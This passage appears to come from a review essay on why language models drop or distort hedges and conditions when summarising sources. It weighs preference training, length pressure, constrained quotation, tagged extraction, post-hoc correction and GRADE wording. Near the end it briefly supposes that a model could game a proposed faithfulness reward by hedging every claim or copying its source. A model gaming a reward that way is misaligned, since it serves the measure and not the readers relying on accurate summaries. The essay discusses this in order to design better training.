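The human preferences used to train such reward models were much less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model, one of which contains summaries. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the raters didn't favour emphatic language either.

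Answer quality could explain part of this small difference, because an answer containing "I'm not sure" may also be more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues pooled the four datasets, so their result doesn't show how raters treated hedges in summaries. But a reward model trained on such data may turn even a slight preference into a consistent penalty for hedging.

All these tests concern a model's doubt about its own answer. A model could learn to hide that doubt and still report the doubts of a source's author. Preference training could even help models keep the author's qualifications, if raters could see the source and rejected summaries that overstated it.

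Results from newer models suggest that preference training doesn't always make text more confident. In the news-rewriting test by Belem and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-6-astra added many unsupported qualifications when asked to satisfy peer reviewers. Zhou and colleagues tested models available in 2023, and developers have changed their training since then. The effect of preference training on hedges probably depends on which answers the developer rewards.

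### Pressure to be short

Leaving out a qualification saves space, but how much depends on the qualification. Shortening "The pump may leak" to "The pump leaks" saves one word, while shortening "Guests can use the pool if they book a day ahead" to "Guests can use the pool" saves six of eleven. If models dropped qualifications mainly to save space, they should drop conditions and long scope restrictions far more often than single-word hedges.

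Lack of space also can't explain why models add hedges or lower a claim's certainty, as all five models in the study by Belem and colleagues often did. Several of those models overstated claims in many rewrites that were about as long as their sources, so space seems to be a contributing cause at most. The experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* show that a text can be short without overstating its source.

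Jang and colleagues provide some evidence on very short summaries. They had models write an abstract of each paper and, separately, a summary of at most 64 tokens (about 50 words). Depending on the model, an entailment program classified 89.4% to 95.4% of the short summaries as following from the same model's abstract, and at most 0.4% as contradicting it. Short summaries that dropped a qualification should be among the 5% to 11% that were not classified as following from the abstract.

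But this test would miss many dropped qualifications. If a model left the same limit out of both the abstract and the short summary, the summary would still follow from the abstract. The program could also have overlooked a missing "may". And since the researchers didn't ask for the same summary at several lengths, the result doesn't show how many more qualifications a longer summary would keep.

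A direct test would have a model summarise the same documents in, for example, 25, 50, 100 and 200 words. Counting the qualifications in each summary would not be enough, because a longer summary contains more claims. A better measure is

survival rate = claims that keep their qualification ÷ qualified claims that the summary includes

If models drop qualifications for lack of space, longer summaries should qualify a larger share of the claims they include, not just a larger number. Suppose a document makes ten qualified claims. A 50-word summary includes two and keeps both qualifications, while a 200-word summary includes eight and keeps six. The longer summary has three times as many qualifications, but it keeps them for only 75% of the claims it includes, compared with 100% for the shorter one.

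### A comparison that would separate the causes

The clearest experiment would give the same sources to one model before and after preference training and hold the length of its summaries fixed. Raters' choices can depend on length as well as wording, so preference training may change both. Researchers could ask for 50 words and keep only outputs of 45 to 55. Repeating the test at 200 words would show the effect of allowing longer summaries. Testing an instruction-tuned version that had not yet received preference training would separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training.

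| Main cause | Base model | Same model after preference training | With a higher word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | drops many qualifications, especially in news style | about the same | little change |
| Preference training | drops few | drops many more | little change |
| Pressure to be short | drops many at 50 words | about the same | drops fewer |

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to show every version of a model some examples of documents with summaries. The examples could themselves teach a model to keep or drop qualifications. To check for this, researchers could run the test twice, once with example summaries that keep every qualification and once with example summaries that drop some.

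The sources should include plain claims as well as hedged ones, because a model that adds "may" everywhere would otherwise seem to preserve hedges well. Using findings from SPICED would also let us compare the models with journalists who wrote about the same research. If the base model changed certainty about as often as the journalists did, and the preference-trained version changed it much more often, imitation would explain the base model's changes and preference training would explain the increase.

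## Trials of methods for keeping qualifications

Belem and colleagues found that rewording the prompt removes only some of the errors. Other methods force the model to quote its source, store a claim's limits as data, correct the model's output afterwards or change its training. Most trials of these methods measured something broader than lost qualifications, so they give only indirect evidence of how many hedges and conditions each method preserves.

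### Forcing a model to quote

A word-for-word quotation keeps any "may" or "if" that falls inside it, but models asked to quote often misquote. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system that prevents this. They designed it for work such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow approved manuals exactly. It controls the model's choice of words as it writes:

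1. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket.
2. A program finds every word or word fragment that would continue an exact match with one of the retrieved passages.
3. The program sets the score of all other words to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. It can still close the bracket at any point.
4. Once the bracket closes, the model writes freely again.

With three small open models, 98% to 100% of the bracketed quotations appeared word for word in the passages. An earlier method, SEMQA, calls for bracketed quotations but doesn't restrict them. Its lowest rate of exact matches was 37%, on a set of medical questions. In one case, the source described a test for air traffic controllers as open to "anyone irrespective of experience", but SEMQA's supposed quotation was "anyone in the general public".

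The main drawback is the time it takes. An answer took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds on the medical questions, which came with long passages, and 1.6 to 2.5 seconds on SEMQA.

The restriction guarantees that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they are the right words. For two of the three models, the share of quotations that exactly matched the reference answer barely changed (from 20% to 21% for Llama 3.1 8B, for example). The model still decides where a quotation starts and stops, as Signé and colleagues acknowledge. Given "Tenants can keep a dog if the landlord agrees in writing", it could quote only "Tenants can keep a dog". It could also drop a hedge by starting the quotation just after "may". Both quotations would count as perfect, and the researchers didn't test whether quotations included the conditions they needed.

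A stricter version would let the bracket close only at the end of a sentence. This would keep a condition that comes at the end of the quoted sentence, but make answers longer and less fluent. The researchers didn't try it.

### Misleading summaries made of copied sentences

Even whole sentences can mislead when a program copies them out of context. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, examined 1,600 news summaries from 16 programs that only copy sentences or clauses. Annotators found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of the summaries. Most of the examples in the table come from an article about an Indian army team that planned to clear rubbish from Mount Everest.

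| Problem | Summaries (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "he" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9 | The team seems to be going because most climbers fail to reach the top |
| Such a word has nothing clear to refer to | 15.4 | A summary begins "That's why" without giving the reason |
| A sentence or clause connects to the wrong text | 1.1 | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs into "to clean up the trash" |
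| A sentence or clause lacks the text it depends on | 10.7 | A summary begins "But they do leave their trash" |
| The summary misleads in some other way | 4.9 | Readers may think that footballers and wrestlers won a steak-eating contest |

These programs are now old, so the percentages are history, but a current model that answers in quotations could make the same mistakes.

None of the five types specifically covers lost qualifications. For example, a parking rule copied without the heading that limits it to disabled badge holders has no stray pronoun or linking word, so it could count only as misleading in some other way. Annotators often disagreed about that type. Of the 149 summaries that at least one annotator marked as misleading in some other way, both annotators marked only 79.

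Among the methods of selecting sentences for a summary, copying the first three sentences of an article caused the fewest problems, because those sentences usually keep the context they need. Two programs that picked the sentences or clauses closest to a human-written summary caused the most. Quoting one continuous passage is therefore safer than joining fragments, although in a benefit rule or clinical guideline a qualification may be several paragraphs away from the claim it limits.

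### Storing qualifications in separate fields

Another approach is to record each qualification in its own field, so a program can check whether it is still there. MinIE, a 2017 program, extracts facts from text as a subject, a relation and an object, and moves negation, certainty, attribution and quantities into separate annotations. Some similar programs instead leave a hedge inside the relation, as in "X, may influence, Y", according to *MIST* (2022), a study of modal verbs in scientific papers.

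*OPIEC* (2019), a collection of facts extracted with a version of MinIE, gives the example of David Heyman saying that Kenneth Branagh will probably not play Gilderoy Lockhart. MinIE splits the sentence roughly as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Core fact | Gilderoy Lockhart, be played by, Kenneth Branagh |
| Polarity | negative |
| Modality | possibility |
| Attribution | David Heyman |

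The modality field has only two values, certainty and possibility. "Probably" and "might" therefore get the same label, so a model that wrote a summary from the label alone would have no basis for choosing between them. Modal verbs also have several meanings. "Farms may flood" expresses a possibility, while "farms may apply for aid" gives permission. *MIST* proposes labelling what each verb means instead of only marking its presence.

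*OPIEC* added fields for time and place, but its annotations, unlike TriQua's, have no field for conditions. OPIEC's annotations were built for extracting facts, so they don't show whether a model writing from the fields would keep the limits on a claim.

Arbuzov, Dave and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to customer-service calls in *Clarify, Then Focus*. A model rewrites each call as short statements that record who spoke and where in the call. Each statement then gets three tags, one for what the speaker is doing (such as offering or refusing), one for the subject, and one for how the speaker holds the claim. This last "qualification" tag has six possible values, including "actual" and "intent".

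In one call, a customer says she will get a cell phone after she moves. The statement keeps "after I move", and its tags mark it as an intended acceptance of the phone service. In an invented call, a customer turns down a phone service with "no, I'm good for now". The statement keeps the time limit as "right now", but its tags record an actual refusal. A program that counted refusals by their tags would treat this customer the same as one who had refused permanently.

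Arbuzov and colleagues tested whether the statements helped a classifier decide when the company should stop offering a customer a product. On 66 calls labelled by people, the classifier's F1 rose from 0.79 with the raw transcripts to 0.82 with the statements, a difference of one correctly identified call. Some weaker language models did better still when they received only the statements tagged with the relevant product. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher with all the statements (0.86) than with only those tagged with the product (0.82), so filtering by tag may sometimes remove useful evidence.

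The researchers estimate that running the system on a million calls costs about $265 for preparation with a small model, plus about $7 per question. Having Haiku answer one question about the same calls would cost about $1,900. These estimates exclude the cost of designing the tags for a particular business and training the models.

The researchers didn't measure how accurate the qualification tags were or how many qualifications survived the rewriting. They warn that the rewriting can lose qualifications, which will then be missing from every later answer based on the stored statements.

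### Correcting a text after it is written

A model can also compare a finished text with its source and restore what is missing. Li and colleagues tested this on news previews, each made up of a headline and a picture. Their system, OMGuard, works in four steps:

1. It describes what a reader would understand from the preview alone.
2. It describes what a reader would understand from the full article.
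3. It compares the two, decides whether the preview is misleading and explains why.
4. If the preview is misleading, it uses the explanation to rewrite the headline, adding at most three words.

A model sorted the misleading previews into categories devised by human experts, and 67% fell under missing background or conditions. Adding the missing information was often enough to fix these previews without extensively rewriting the headline.

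Finding the omission was harder than repairing it. The table gives the percentage of misleading previews each model corrected when it could freely reword the headline.

| Model | Given a correct explanation of the problem | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 88 | 27 |
| OMGuard (the same model after further training) | 95 | 75 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 90 | 56 |

The extra training covered only how to detect and explain misleading previews, yet it nearly tripled the small model's success at correcting them. When models were told only that a preview was misleading, and not why, the success rate fell to 17%.

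These rates are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the researchers kept only previews that a new headline could fix. When the picture caused the false impression, new wording often didn't help.

False alarms are another drawback. In a test where half of the previews were misleading, OMGuard detected 88% of the misleading ones but flagged 16% of the others. If only 10 in every 100 previews were misleading, it would correctly flag about 9 and wrongly flag about 14, so most of its rewrites would change headlines that needed no correction. Li and colleagues also warn that a rewrite can introduce a new distortion.

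The three-word limit would be a problem for conditional claims, because "in mice" or "for tenants" fits but "if the landlord agrees in writing" takes six words. A system for correcting summaries would need a more flexible limit. It would also need its own test, because the 67% figure covers other missing background as well as missing conditions.

### Fixed wording for graded evidence

Many medical reviewers make their hedges consistent by using GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Each rating has its own wording. The rating depends on the risk of bias in the studies, how precise and consistent their results are, how directly they address the question, and whether unpublished studies may be missing.

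*There is life beyond the statistical significance* describes the version used by Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. This version combines the rating with the size of the effect. The table gives examples for a treatment that reduces a risk.

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces |
| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces |
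| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce |
| Very low | the effect is very uncertain | the effect is very uncertain |

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, developed wording for stating how certain a review's evidence is. They held workshops with 80 people and surveyed 110 people who write or use reviews, and they revised any statement that at least 40% found unacceptable. More than 60% accepted the statements for high, moderate and low certainty. This shows that people who work with reviews accept the wording, but it does not show that patients know "probably" and "may" stand for different levels of certainty.

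With fixed wording, a program can check a summary without judging its tone. If the rating is "low" and the summary uses "reduces", the program can reject the sentence or change the verb to "may reduce".

Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) tested a looser method in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*. They gave ChatGPT-4o the abstracts of 18 reviews and a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group then assessed its summaries and the published human-written ones without knowing which were which. The assessors judged that the summary described the limits of the evidence well enough in 64% of assessments of ChatGPT's summaries and 36% of assessments of the human ones.

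ChatGPT did better than the human authors but still fell short in about a third of assessments. The assessors also co-wrote the study, and they didn't separately score whether each summary used the right verb for its rating. The trial also didn't test a program that checks or inserts the verbs.

Fixed wording also requires someone to supply the rating. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers can recover the strength of evidence from a model's internal activity, but not from the grades the model states. Developers should therefore take the rating from the review rather than ask the model for one.

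Many papers have no certainty rating. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, uses GRADE wording only where a review gave a rating, and otherwise reports only whether the difference was statistically significant. A model could follow the same rule. But GRADE wording covers only certainty, so a sentence that uses it correctly can still omit the patients' ages or the dose.

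### Rewarding faithful claims during training

Developers could also train models to keep qualifications by rewarding outputs that match their sources. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of large models, describes a general reward of this kind. A model judge extracts the claims from each paragraph of an answer and rewrites them to stand alone. It then checks most of them against the evidence. A claim without its own evidence can still pass if it follows from something already established in the answer. A separate reward depends on whether the answer covers a list of points, each marked as "helpful" or "required".

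The first reward should discourage a model from changing "may cause" to "causes", as long as the judge keeps the hedge when it extracts the claim. The second would discourage leaving out a condition only if someone had put that condition on the list. Both effects are predictions from the design, because the reward is for supported claims in general, not for preserving certainty or scope. Checking claims during training can require many calls to the judge, which adds computing time.

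A reward for entailment alone could also teach a model to hedge too much, because a source entails weaker versions of its own claims. A model with low confidence in its reading of a source could add "may" to every claim without lowering its reward.

A better reward would penalise changes in both directions. Using δ, the change in certainty that Belem and colleagues define, it could be

reward = −|δ|

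The reward is highest, at zero, when the rewrite is exactly as certain as its source. This suggestion is untested and has two foreseeable problems. A model could get the full reward by copying the source, so the training would also have to reward clear, short writing. The model would also learn the mistakes of the judge that measured the changes in certainty.

### Which qualifications a short summary must keep

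A summary that keeps every qualification may be too long to be useful. Under the entailment rule, it must keep at least those needed for each shortened claim to follow from its source.

Suppose a review covers nine trials that ran from 2015 to 2023. It concludes that a daily 30-minute walking programme probably reduces falls in people over 70 who live at home, provided that a physiotherapist supervises it. It adds that the programme probably does not reduce fractures.

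| Detail removed | Does the remaining claim follow? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| number and dates of the trials | yes | remove it |
| "probably" | no | keep it |
| "daily 30-minute" | no, the claim would include a weekly stroll | keep it |
| "over 70 who live at home" | no, the claim would include care homes and younger people | keep it |
| supervision by a physiotherapist | no | keep it |
| the finding on fractures | yes | keep it if possible, because readers may expect fewer falls to mean fewer fractures |

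The main finding then fits into 15 words: "Daily 30-minute walks supervised by a physiotherapist probably reduce falls in over-70s living at home." Shortening "supervised by a physiotherapist" to "supervised" would save three more words, but the claim would also cover walks supervised by a volunteer.

If even 15 words are too many, the summary can give the topic without the result, as in "The review examines whether walking prevents falls in older people." For a rule with many conditions, it can state what the answer depends on. If an airline gives refunds only to passengers who cancel within 24 hours, "Refunds depend on when you cancel" is true and lets passengers know what to check. These summaries are less informative, but they don't mislead readers.

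Even the shortest summary should state how certain the evidence is, which usually takes one word with GRADE wording. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, tells authors to state certainty wherever they report results, including in the abstract.

A summary can describe the limits of the evidence and still be easy to read. In the trial by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues, ChatGPT's summaries described those limits more often than human-written ones did, and readers rated them easier to read, with a median score of 10 out of 10 compared with 8. The two sets differed in other ways, so this doesn't show how adding a limit affects readability. A direct test would compare two versions of the same summary, one with a condition and one without, and measure how long readers took to read each and whether they could apply the rule correctly.
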